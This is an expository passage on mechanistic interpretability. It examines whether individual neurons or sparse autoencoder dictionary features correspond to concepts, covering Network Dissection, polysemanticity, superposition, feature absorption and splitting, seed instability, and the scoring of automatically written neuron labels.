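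Interventions inside the network avoid the rewriting but may produce activations that the network never produces by itself. Abraham and colleagues warn of this for methods that alter internal representations without careful control. Interchange interventions reduce the risk because each swapped value comes from a real input, but the combination can still be new. Swapping the value for stripes from a photograph of a deckchair into the network as it processes a brown horse may put it in a state that no photograph would. We would then learn how the network responds to that state, but perhaps not how it recognises zebras. Joshi and colleagues raise a related concern that steering may work through a shortcut the model doesn't normally use.

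The best available check on an altered activation is to make the same change in the input and compare the effects on the output. If painting stripes on the horse in the photograph changes the output in the same way as altering the activation, the altered activation is probably a fair stand-in for stripes. This check isn't available for a hidden variable that nobody knows how to change in the world.

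## Can a single neuron be a concept?

If each neuron stood for one concept, researchers could read a concept from one neuron's activation and intervene by changing that value, without first searching for hidden variables or fitting a probe. Neurons are also plausible candidates for concepts because a layer typically applies a function such as ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero, to each neuron separately. This distinguishes the neurons' axes from other directions in activation space.

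Early discoveries encouraged the idea that a single neuron can be a concept. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) mentions a neuron that detects table lamps in a network trained only to classify places. There is also some support from research on brains. *Letting the neural code speak* (2026) reports that for most of the neurons studied in two visual areas of macaque monkeys, a description in words was enough to generate new images with extremely high or low responses, although the study predicted these responses rather than recording them.

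### How Network Dissection names a neuron

Bau and colleagues wanted to measure how well neurons match concepts instead of judging by eye. They assembled a collection of pictures with labels for 1,197 concepts, from colours to whole scenes, and most of the labels mark exactly which pixels show the concept. In the image networks they studied, a neuron computes a value at each position in the picture, which gives an activation map. To name a neuron:

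1. Find the value that the neuron exceeds at only 0.5% of positions across the whole collection.
2. Enlarge each activation map to the size of the picture and mark the area above that value.
3. For each concept, compare the marked area M with the labelled area L, adding up over the pictures: IoU = |M ∩ L| / |M ∪ L|, the overlap divided by the union.
4. Name the neuron after the concept with the highest score, provided that the score is above 0.04.

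A perfect match scores 1, so 0.04 is a very low bar. Neurons can also clear it in quite different ways. Suppose the collection has a million pixels and three neurons each mark 5,000 of them:

| Name given | Pixels showing the concept | Overlap | Union | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lamp | 5,000 | 400 | 9,600 | 0.042 |
| Sky | 100,000 | 5,000 | 100,000 | 0.050 |
| Doorknob | 250 | 250 | 5,000 | 0.050 |

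The "lamp" neuron misses 92% of the lamp pixels, and 92% of what it marks isn't a lamp. The "sky" neuron marks only sky but misses nearly all of it. The "doorknob" neuron marks every doorknob, but 95% of the area it marks is something else.

The bar is low partly because of the 0.5% cut. No neuron can score above 0.05 for a concept that covers a tenth of all pixels, so a much higher bar would rule out common concepts entirely. Bau and colleagues note that moving the bar changes how many neurons get a name but not how networks rank. This makes the method good enough for comparing networks, which was their main use for it, but not for trusting the name of a particular neuron.

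The method also keeps only the best label for each neuron, even if the neuron passes the test for several concepts, and it can't use a concept that the collection lacks. People had described one neuron as a window detector, but the method labelled it "chequered". Raters who saw the pictures that most activated each neuron accepted 71% of the method's labels in the last convolutional layer of one network, compared with 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted only 37% of the method's labels. These figures cover only the neurons that people could interpret, which were 194 of the 256 in the last layer.

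### The rotation test

The best evidence for neurons in this work comes from a different experiment. Earlier researchers had found that random mixtures of neurons were as easy to interpret as single neurons, in which case there would be nothing special about a neuron with a name. Bau and colleagues took the 256 neurons of that last layer and applied a random rotation Q to their activations. The next layer can undo the rotation:

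g(Qᵀ · Q h(x)) = g(h(x))

The network therefore classifies every picture as before, but each axis is now a mixture of the old neurons. The number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Training had evidently lined up many concepts with individual neurons, because the number should have stayed about the same if concepts lay along most directions.

I would expect few random directions to be good rivals, however, and the experiment doesn't compare neurons with directions that someone has chosen well.

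Neurons don't inevitably align with concepts, either. Batch normalisation, a common technique that rescales activations during training, left accuracy about the same but made the neurons much less interpretable.

### Neurons with unrelated meanings

Many neurons respond to things that seem to have nothing in common. The most famous is in InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet) and responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) shows another that responds to dog noses and metal poles. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, and Anthropic (2023) concluded from them that the neuron is not a natural unit for human understanding.

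Whether a neuron is polysemantic depends on whether the things it responds to count as unrelated. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) separates polysemantic neurons from "faceted" ones, such as a cutlery neuron that responds to knives, forks and spoons, but calls the distinction subjective for now. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) points out that a neuron that responds to both cats and dogs has one meaning if the concept is "mammal" and two if the concepts are species.

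The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more properties of its input than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) lists polysemantic neurons among the observations behind this theory. Four neurons could represent six properties by using a different pair for each:

| Property | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
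| Boat | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Tree | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lamp | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Sock | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Every neuron here responds to three unrelated things. A neuron in the next layer can still detect cars by computing max(0, A + B − 1), where A and B are the activations of the two neurons that respond to cars. The result is 1 for a car and 0 for any of the other five things on its own. A cat next to a lamp would also turn on both neurons and set off the car detector, so the scheme works only if the six things seldom appear together.

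Superposition implies that some neurons are polysemantic, but neurons can be polysemantic without it. If one neuron computes size plus brightness and another computes size minus brightness, both respond to both properties, even though there are as many neurons as properties. A rotation would separate these two properties, whereas no rotation can give six properties their own axes in a four-dimensional space. Lecomte and co-workers suggest in a preliminary report that polysemantic neurons can also arise incidentally during training. Superposition is therefore only one possible explanation for the polysemantic neurons that researchers observe.

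### What the neuron does to the output

Overlap scores and lists of strongly activating inputs are evidence only about the first of Freiesleben's two conditions, coactivation, and not about whether the neuron plays the concept's role in the prediction. Barez and colleagues include both conditions in their definition of a polysemantic neuron, which must be strongly active for two distinct concepts and influence behaviour associated with each. By that definition, the InceptionV1 neuron's strong activation on pictures of cats and cars isn't enough to show that it is polysemantic.

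A neuron that responds to unrelated inputs can still look like a single concept when we consider its effect on the output. A neuron in a language model adds one fixed vector, multiplied by the neuron's activation, to a running total that later layers read. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that is active both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John", since the program is called John the Ripper. Across the cases sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

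That figure counts cases rather than neurons, and the two Johns are linked by a name, which is hardly a concept in the sense that "bird" is. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) likewise attributes much apparent polysemanticity to words with several senses. Still, researchers can use the fixed vector to intervene on a model. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that vectors from single neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did.

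The evidence is weaker for the other half of the claim, that each concept has its own neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Removing one neuron may therefore have little effect even if its label is right.

### Several descriptions, or several ranges

One response to polysemantic neurons is to give each neuron more than one description. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) take 1,000 passages from the top 1% of a neuron's activations, group them by meaning into five clusters, and have a language model describe each cluster. The less alike the five descriptions are, the more polysemantic the neuron.

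Each description is tested by generating ten texts that fit it and checking whether the neuron responds more strongly to these than to 1,000 random texts. For GPT-2 XL, the best of a neuron's five descriptions had an average AUC of 0.85, compared with 0.64 for an earlier method that gives only one description. But taking the best of five guesses would raise the score even for a neuron with a single meaning, and the average over all five was only 0.65. For Llama 3.1 8B, the average over all five was 0.52, barely better than chance.

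The clusters are also a weak point, because an algorithm that has to produce five groups will do so whether or not the data contains five distinct groups. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead breaks a long explanation into separate conditions and groups those that belong together. In *Disentangling Polysemantic Neurons with a Null-Calibrated Polysemanticity Index and Causal Patch Interventions*, Gupta and Kumar (2025) compare clusters in image networks with a null baseline and still find neurons that split into coherent groups, especially in later layers.

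Two good descriptions of a neuron may still describe one concept. Kopf and colleagues give the example of a GPT-2 XL neuron that earlier work had considered possibly monosemantic. PRISM's descriptions of it include quantities and indefinite articles, but these could count as one concept, because "three" and "a" are both determiners, words that introduce a noun.

Haider, Rizwan and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons Speak in Ranges*, instead divide a neuron's activation scale into ranges. They found that different concepts tend to produce activations of different sizes, with little overlap. If sport gives values around 2 and politics gives values around 4, one can suppress politics by altering the activation only when it is near 4. Such interventions changed the target concept with much less damage to other concepts than switching off the whole neuron. Unlike PRISM's clusters, these results provide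 evidence about functional role. But different ranges could reflect degrees of a single concept. A "bird" neuron might give 4 for robins and 2 for penguins, and someone who labelled the two birds separately would find two separate ranges.

### Cammarata's case for clean neurons

*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay by Cammarata from the interpretability company Goodfire, argues that the field misread its main examples. In one of them, a circuit in InceptionV1 that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, a car detector seemed to spread its information over unrelated dog neurons. For this to be superposition, a later part of the network must read the combination of those neurons, as max(0, A + B − 1) does in the example above, but Cammarata now reports that nothing in the network does.

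Cammarata also retrained InceptionV1 with ordinary improvements to its architecture but the same size and training data. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were in the new version. Neurons in smaller versions covered coarser concepts, such as many kinds of car, rather than mixing unrelated things. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of "neuron poles" (a neuron's positive or negative side) in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job, often with small related offshoots, but warns that this figure depends on how many weak activations one counts and what one regards as a single thing.

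The offshoots come from what Cammarata calls recursive generalisation. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". This explains well how a neuron comes to have odd combinations of meanings, but it doesn't show that the neuron ends up with one meaning. Similarly, the computer mouse was named after the animal, but people still have a separate concept for each.

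A stronger claim is that the neuron detects a single idea that people have no ready word for. *polysemanticity is a misnomer*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues this using the Persian concept of tarouf, which English can describe only in a long phrase. Its main example is a neuron that responds to both erotic stories and cooking instructions. The post suggests that their common theme is sensory pleasure, but also notes that the two kinds of text seem to be connected by the word "cream".

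### An experiment that could decide

These explanations of the "cream" neuron make different predictions about texts that nobody used to find them:

| New text | Two separate meanings | Sensory pleasure | The word "cream" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions for boiling plain rice | Active | Inactive | Inactive |
| A long soak in a hot bath | Inactive | Active | Inactive |
| A leaflet about antifungal cream | Inactive | Inactive | Active |

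As a control, researchers should also write joint descriptions for pairs of groups taken from different neurons, because an inventive person can find a theme in almost any two groups of texts. If two groups from the same neuron share a real pattern, a description of that pattern should predict new activations much better than the control descriptions do.

They would then have to test the neuron's functional role by switching it off. If the neuron detects pleasure, this should change the model's predictions similarly for recipes and love scenes. If it has two meanings, the model should get worse at predicting food words in recipes and words for bodies in love scenes, depending on which other neurons are active.

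In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied neurons in a Qwen model. They grouped each neuron's activations by the neurons that cause them and the neurons they affect, instead of by topic. Most neurons had only one group or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were polysemantic. Using only a neuron's description, they could write texts that activated it more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens. Replacing a neuron's strong activations with ones predicted from its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing it.

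This favours Cammarata's view for most neurons in that model, at least when they are strongly active. The descriptions also predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would be active in a passage, but the comparison was with random text. Distinguishing a passage about a hot bath from one about a tube of antifungal cream would be harder, and passages like these are needed to test whether a neuron responds to a theme or a word.

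## Are dictionary features concepts?

The superposition hypothesis holds that a layer represents more properties than it has neurons. If so, researchers could look for the directions of those properties and use them in place of neurons. The most popular tool for this is the sparse autoencoder, which produces a dictionary of directions. Many of these directions seem to stand for something people recognise. They may be the model's concepts, or they may be just one of many workable ways to describe its activations.

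### From an activation to a short list

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that researchers train on the activations of a larger one, which stays unchanged. It processes each activation h in three steps:

1. The encoder computes a score for every dictionary feature, W_enc h + b_enc. There are usually several times as many features as neurons.
2. An activation rule sets most of the scores to zero. ReLU removes negative scores, JumpReLU removes scores below a threshold that it learns for each feature, and TopK keeps only the k highest. The scores that remain are the coefficients z.
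3. The decoder multiplies each feature's vector by its coefficient and adds up the results: ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec.

Training adjusts the encoder and decoder together to minimise

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term measures how badly the sum reproduces the activation. The second penalizes the coefficients, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. TopK doesn't need the penalty because k already limits the number of active features. Each feature's vector is normally fixed at length 1. Otherwise, as Barez and colleagues explain, training could reduce the penalty by shrinking the coefficients and lengthening the vectors, without making fewer features active.

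The training loss is lower when a few features reconstruct an activation accurately, but it doesn't measure whether those features mean anything. People look for the meaning afterwards, usually by asking a language model to describe the texts on which a feature is most active.

### Why the features look like concepts

The descriptions are often very specific. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) mentions features for Hebrew script and sycophantic phrases in language models, and for barbers and dog shadows in vision models. The best-known example is the Golden Gate Bridge direction described earlier, which Anthropic found with a sparse autoencoder in 2024 without having to think of the bridge in advance. The direction is active for the bridge and affects what the model writes, so it comes close to meeting both of Freiesleben's conditions.

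Dictionary features also separate human-defined concepts better than neurons do, at least by some measures. In *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) listed the 80 neurons in Gemma-2-2B with the highest average activation for each of four parts of speech. The four lists overlapped by about 38%, compared with about 18% for dictionary features. They also scored how distinct each unit's activations were for different labels, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). On encyclopedia entries in 14 categories, neurons averaged 0.405 and the features of a large dictionary averaged 0.680.

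This is a real improvement, but the comparison favored the dictionaries. The neurons were coordinates of the model's hidden state, which have no activation function of their own, rather than the kind of neuron Shone and Dunlap found useful for steering. A unit active for only one label also scores 1 automatically, which favors features that are rarely active.

Fereidouni and colleagues tested whether dictionary features or neurons work better for removing a concept from a model. When they suppressed only the activations typical of the concept, using their own method, features did better in 38 of 40 comparisons. When they switched off whole features or neurons, features did better in only 19 of 40. If a feature and a concept were the same thing, switching off the feature should have been the cleanest way to remove the concept.

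A good description doesn't show that a feature is a concept the model has learned. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained sparse autoencoders on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, and automatic descriptions of the resulting features could still score highly. The features presumably picked up patterns in the text that even a random network preserves.

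### Splitting and absorption

A feature in a small dictionary often splits into several in a larger one. For example, a feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into features for letters, digits and encoded ASCII. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, found one feature for tokens that start with a small "l" and another for a capital "L". Splitting isn't necessarily a problem, since people have both the concept of furniture and the concept of a chair. But it means that whether "starts with L" appears as one feature or two depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose.

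Absorption is a more serious problem. Chanin and colleagues found a feature in a Gemma-2-2B dictionary that seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. The feature was inactive for "short", although the model could spell the word and a linear probe detected the S. A separate feature for "short" was active instead.

To see why training produces this, suppose the first number in an activation represents "starts with S" and the second represents whatever is specific to "short". Then "sun" is (1, 0) and "short" is (1, 1). Two dictionaries can reproduce both words perfectly:

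| Dictionary | Feature vectors | Coefficients for "sun" | Coefficients for "short" | Sum for "short" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | 1 and 0 | 1 and 1 | 2 |
| Absorbed | (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | 1 and 0 | 0 and 1.41 | 1.41 |

Training leads to the second dictionary because it has a lower loss. Its "short" feature includes the S, and its "starts with S" feature is inactive on "short". The encoder can easily compute the "starts with S" feature as max(0, first number − second number), which is 1 for "sun" and 0 for "short".

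Chanin and colleagues confirmed that something similar happens in the real model. Removing the "short" feature hurt the model's ability to name the word's first letter far more than removing any other feature did. After they took the S component out of the feature's vector, removing the feature made little difference. The model therefore did represent the first letter, but the dictionary included that information in the "short" feature.

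"A is for Absorption" reports that a general feature often stays inactive on inputs that a more specific feature covers. It found this problem, called absorption, in every language-model autoencoder it tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. Absorption was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries, and the paper's test probably undercounts it, because it only counts cases where one other feature clearly has the largest effect. Researchers usually check a feature by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly, which can't include those on which it is wrongly inactive. A safety monitor based on a "deception" feature could therefore miss the kinds of deception that have their own features.

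### A dictionary of another size

Some researchers hoped that a large enough dictionary would contain the model's true units. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call units canonical if they are unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). They compared GPT-2 dictionaries ranging from 768 to 98,304 features.

Of the 1,536 features in the second-smallest dictionary, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of them responds to the phrase "make sure". Adding such features to the smallest dictionary generally improved its reconstructions, so it had missed some information entirely rather than just represented it more coarsely.

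To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a second sparse autoencoder on the feature vectors of a dictionary with 49,152 entries. The "Einstein" feature broke down into parts for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given only descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature from five options 73% of the time. But the parts accounted for just 55% of the variation in the feature vectors.

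Combined features arise for the same reason as absorption. A dictionary that lists three colours and three shapes separately needs six features, two of which are active for a blue square. A dictionary with one feature for each combination needs nine, but only one is active at a time.

A feature can be a concept without being atomic. On the classical theory, "bachelor" is a concept made of "unmarried" and "man". The problem with a "blue square" feature is that the network may represent colour and shape separately, in which case the combination comes from the dictionary.

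### The same data with another seed

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which training starts. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, changed only the seed and kept the model, data and data order the same. Two dictionaries of about 32,000 features for the small language model Pythia 160M shared 42% of their features. Two dictionaries of about 131,000 features for Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Across nine Pythia runs, about 35% of the features in a dictionary had no counterpart in any of the other eight. Some of these had good descriptions, such as abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases.

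Gerasimov and colleagues found more agreement between dictionaries than Paulo and Belrose did. They trained 96 dictionaries for GPT-2 and called a feature stable if at least 95% of the other dictionaries had a close match, and unstable if at most 5% did. About 52% of features were stable and 10% unstable, and on average a feature had a 75% chance of reappearing in another run. The two studies' figures don't contradict each other, because the studies used different models and dictionary sizes, and Paulo and Belrose had a stricter rule for matching features.

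The unstable features also mattered less. Masking them barely affected GPT-2's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues masked four times as many unstable features as stable ones. Many of the unstable features responded to word fragments. More training didn't remove them, and their share levelled off at about 8%.

The unstable features differed from run to run, but together they covered much the same subspace, just as different pairs of axes can describe the same plane. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this idea on artificial data in which 20 of the 100 true features lay in one plane. Features from that plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, while the rest almost always did. In such cases the subspace is a better candidate for a concept than any vector in it.

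The choice of seed also affects interventions. Squires and Ravikumar point out that the same change to an extracted concept can alter the activations differently from one run to the next. Two teams could each switch off a feature labelled "Einstein" and remove different information from the model.

### What each kind of autoencoder can find

The activation rule limits which concepts a single feature can match. Hindupur and colleagues show that a ReLU or JumpReLU feature has a single flat boundary. If a layer represents temperature along a line, one such feature can't match "lukewarm", which lies between cold and hot.

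TopK features compete with one another, so the boundaries between them are more flexible, but the method assumes that concepts differ in angle. It also uses the same number of features for every input, which does not suit a model whose concepts have different numbers of dimensions, such as one in which truth takes up a line and the days of the week take up a plane. Hindupur and colleagues designed an autoencoder called SpaDE to handle both difficulties, and in their tests it found concepts that the other autoencoders missed.

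These methods can all return only directions, whatever form the model's concepts take. Bhalla and colleagues contrast them with methods that treat concepts as points and reconstruct each activation as a weighted average of a few landmarks.

A list of active features may also leave out how concepts combine. McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, note that if an activation is just the sum of vectors for "cats", "chase" and "dogs", then "cats chase dogs" and "dogs chase cats" have the same activation. A dictionary could include separate features for "cats as subject" and "cats as object", but it would need one for every combination of word and role. They think language models are unlikely to work that way. They found that a formula combining a vector for each word with a vector for its role closely approximated the models' representations.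 Using this formula, they could edit the representation of "the clever doctor helped the lawyer" so that a network behaved as if the lawyer were the clever one. An explanation that only lists "clever", "doctor" and "lawyer" as active concepts would not show which person is clever.

### What people mean by "feature"

Some of the confusion arises because researchers use the word "feature" differently. Leask and colleagues use it for a property of the input that the model computes, and call dictionary entries "latents" to keep the two apart. Squires and Ravikumar use it for the network's raw activations, whose coordinates are neurons. For Joshi and colleagues, a feature is any subspace, whether or not it means anything. Barez and colleagues require a structure in activation space that predicts a concept and causally influences its expression. They also allow features as nodes in a circuit, a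 diagram of the parts of a model that work together to produce some behaviour. Costa and Tolooshams (2026) state in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction* that they use "directions", "features" and "concepts" interchangeably.

A sentence can be true in one of these senses and false in another:

| Claim | True of | False of |
|---|---|---|
| The "starts with S" feature is inactive for "short" | The dictionary entry | The direction that a linear probe finds |
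| The features change with the autoencoder's seed | Many dictionary entries | The network's neurons, since nobody retrained the network |
| The layer has 16,384 features | A dictionary that someone built with 16,384 entries | The layer's neurons, whose number the network's design fixes |
| Removing the feature changes the behaviour | A node in a correct circuit | A dictionary entry that only helps to reconstruct activations |

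The last row is the easiest to get wrong. A feature in Barez and colleagues' sense has a causal influence by definition, but a dictionary entry may not, so assuming that it does still requires an experiment to back it up.

### Useful without being unique

Most critics of equating features with concepts don't want to abandon sparse autoencoders. Paulo and Belrose call the features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space, and Leask and colleagues suggest trying several dictionary sizes to see which suits the task. This pragmatic approach seems right for exploration, because a feature can lead researchers to something nobody thought to look for, which they can then test by other means. Barez and colleagues say that supervised methods such as probes may be more reliable when researchers have already specified the concept.

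Another defence is that researchers can select the better features. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, kept those most likely to reappear, and trained the resulting dictionary briefly. It reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary one. The activation rule also makes a difference, as these figures for GPT-2 dictionaries with about 60 active features per token show:

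| Activation rule | Stable features | Unstable features | Variance explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 81.0% | 0.3% | 83.3% |
| JumpReLU | 62.0% | 3.4% | 88.4% |
| TopK | 52.2% | 9.8% | 89.2% |

A stable feature can still be inaccurate. Absorption results from the penalty on active features, so the same feature could fail to fire on "short" in every run and yet count as perfectly stable.

Newer designs address particular faults. Costa and Tolooshams mention Matryoshka autoencoders, which train nested dictionaries of increasing size, as a response to absorption. *Tree SAE* (2026) arranges features in a hierarchy, so that a general feature and a specific one don't have to compete, and *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) aims for agreement between features learned from different random seeds. Barez and colleagues describe a more drastic approach, in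 which researchers retrain the language model together with the autoencoder and keep the feature vectors at right angles. Each activation then has only one description in terms of the features, but that description applies to the retrained model. Someone who wanted to understand the original would have to show that the two models work alike.

### Before writing "the model has concept X"

Joshi and colleagues hold that a sparse autoencoder by itself shows only that some sparse set of directions reconstructs the training activations well. Suppose a team finds a feature labelled "flattery" and wants to say that the model has the concept of flattery. It would need at least the following evidence:

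1. **Detection.** The team collects flattering texts without looking at the feature's activations, and checks how many the feature misses. If it misses flattering poems, another feature may have absorbed them. The test should also include near misses, such as sincere praise.
2. **Influence.** Barez and colleagues recommend three tests. Removing the feature should reduce flattery (necessity), activating it alone should produce flattery (sufficiency), and neither change should affect other things, such as ordinary politeness (specificity).
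3. **Independence from the dictionary.** The same feature, or at least the same subspace, should turn up with other seeds, dictionary sizes and activation rules. It should not turn up in a network with random weights.

The team can say that the feature detects flattery in texts like those it tested if it has only the first kind of evidence. The second kind would let the team say that the feature influences how much the model flatters. Only the third gives the team a reason to attribute the concept to the model rather than to one particular dictionary.

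Showing that a model lacks a concept is even harder. The smallest GPT-2 dictionary had no feature for "make sure", but a dictionary twice the size, trained on the same layer, had one.

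## Does a word identify the concept?

If a team labels a dictionary feature "flattery", its tests of the feature can be no clearer than that word. Words are still useful because researchers can search a list of labels for "deception" when there are 100,000 features, too many to check by reading example texts. Words also let people specify a concept for an image classifier without collecting photographs.

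Words and concepts don't match one to one. "Bank" can mean a lender or the side of a river, while "sofa" and "couch" mean much the same thing. A label can also be broader than what a neuron responds to, such as "animals" for a neuron that is active only for dogs, or narrower, such as "black cats" for one that is active for all cats. Even labels that sound exact need interpreting. Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, had to decide whether "years between 2000 and 2003" includes 2000 and 2003 before testing that label on a neuron.

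### Same word or same meaning?

If a neuron is active for "bank" in a story about a loan and in a story about a canoe trip, researchers may count it as polysemantic. But it might simply respond to the word. Ait Hou and Hwa tried to separate the two possibilities in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (polysemy is the linguists' term for a word having several meanings). They chose 407 nouns and verbs with at least two clearly different meanings, from a collection of sentences in which people had marked what each word meant. They then paired sentences in four ways and measured how similar the neurons' activations were at the chosen word. The overlaps in this table are invented:

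| | Same meaning | Different meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Same word | "bank" (money) and "bank" (money): 0.60 | "bank" (money) and "bank" (river): 0.50 |
| Different word | "bank" (money) and "lender": 0.30 | "bank" (money) and "kick": 0.20 |

The order of these four numbers is what Ait Hou and Hwa found in nine language models, with between 110 million and 70 billion parameters. Two uses of one word with different meanings overlapped more than two words with the same meaning. To measure the difference, they define a lexical contribution ratio:

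R = (same word only − same meaning only) / (both the same − neither the same)

For the table, R = (0.50 − 0.30) / (0.60 − 0.20) = 0.5. Sharing the word adds 0.30 to the overlap and sharing the meaning adds 0.10, so an R of 0.5 means that the word adds three times as much as the meaning, not that it accounts for half of the overlap. R would be 0 if they added equally and 1 if the word added everything.

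In the largest model, Llama 2 70B, the average overlap was 0.117 for the same word with different meanings and 0.076 for different words with the same meaning, and R was 0.45. If the contributions of word and meaning add up, the word accounts for about 72% of the range. In GPT-2, R fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so on the same assumption the word's share fell from about 87% to 65%.

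This is partly unsurprising, because seven of the nine models process text from left to right and haven't yet processed "muddy" when they reach "bank" in "the bank was muddy". But R also stayed above zero in BERT and ELECTRA, which process the whole sentence at once, so missing context can't be the full explanation. The vectors that enter the network are also identical for both meanings of a word. Ait Hou and Hwa stress that R is slightly higher in GPT-2's first layer than for those input vectors (0.74 against 0.71). By the second layer it has fallen to 0.63, which looks more like a network that represents the word first and its meaning gradually.

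A word used to label a dictionary feature can also fail to identify a concept. In sparse autoencoders for GPT-2 and Pythia-410M, 18–36% of the features that were active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both meanings. The share was no lower in a GPT-2 dictionary with four times as many features. For such a feature, "bank" may be an accurate label if it refers to the word, but not if it refers specifically to the financial institution or the side of a river.

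One GPT-2 feature had the automatic label "intensifying adjectives and adverbs describing sound or scale". It was active for 232 of the ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "kick", regardless of their meaning, and for 47.5% of all inputs. The label is wrong. Ait Hou and Hwa conclude that the feature encodes word form, but this is also hard to accept, because a feature that is active for both "church" and "kick" doesn't identify a particular word either.

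The newest models in the study date from 2023, and the dictionaries come from much smaller models than Llama 2 70B. Only 251 of the 407 words had a usable synonym. The method also needs sentences with labelled meanings, so researchers can't yet run it on arbitrary text. Neurons that can't tell two meanings apart individually may still do so together. In a separate test on 20 words, a classifier using only GPT-2's "sense-blind" neurons chose the right meaning 83.6% of the time, compared with 89.8% for the most selective neurons.

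### How a language model writes and scores a label

Language models now write most labels for neurons and dictionary features, after seeing the passages that activate each one most strongly. To score a label, researchers give it to a scorer, usually another language model, and test whether the scorer can use it to predict the activations of the neuron or feature.

The scorer's task depends on the method. In simulation, it estimates the activation on every token, and the score is the correlation with the real values. In detection, it judges whether a passage contains anything that activates the feature. In fuzzing, it sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the label. Labelling is cheap enough to do in bulk. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports a cost of about $50 for 540 features, including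 $45 for scoring.

### What a good score can miss

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, give a simple example of how scores go wrong. A neuron is active for pets, and the test pictures show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Different scores favour different labels:

| Label | Share of activating pictures that fit the label | Share of fitting pictures that activate the neuron | Overlap divided by union |
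|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

People often check a neuron's label by looking only at pictures that activate the neuron, but then they can't tell "pet" from "animal". If they instead only find new pictures that fit the label and check that the neuron responds, they can't tell "pet" from "dog". The AUC score that Kopf and colleagues used to test several descriptions per neuron has this second weakness.

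Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores by removing half of a correct label's examples or adding as many wrong ones. Only five scores reliably fell in both cases, including the F1 score, overlap divided by union, and correlation on randomly chosen inputs. Adding the wrong examples lowered the correlation for only about 60% of neurons when the inputs were a mixture of top-activating and random passages, which simulation scores normally use.

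Scoring a label on a mixture of top and random passages hides errors because most wrong cases are rare. Suppose a neuron is active only for "2000" and its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". Half of what the label covers is wrong, but its score on five top passages and five random ones will probably be perfect, because "2001" is unlikely to appear in any of them. Huang and colleagues use this example to explain their audit of an early OpenAI project in which GPT-4 labelled about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL. They took 300 labels with simulation scores of at least 0.8. On average, neurons were active for 64% of the phrases that fitted their label, and labels covered 50% of the phrases that activated the neuron. A neuron labelled "days of the week" was active for "Wednesday" but not for "Thursday", and also in a sentence about Philadelphia.

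Newer dictionaries do better, but some of their features still miss cases. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (Tian, Tian and Hu, 2025) used a language model to write new texts resembling those that activate a feature, without using the feature's label. Of 1,347 Gemma 2 features with label scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on no more than half of the new texts. The features seem to be at fault rather than the new texts, since human raters called 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature "indistinguishable" from the originals, compared with 83% of those that activated it. Adding the automatic labels to the instructions made the new texts less likely to activate the feature, which the paper attributes to overly general labels.

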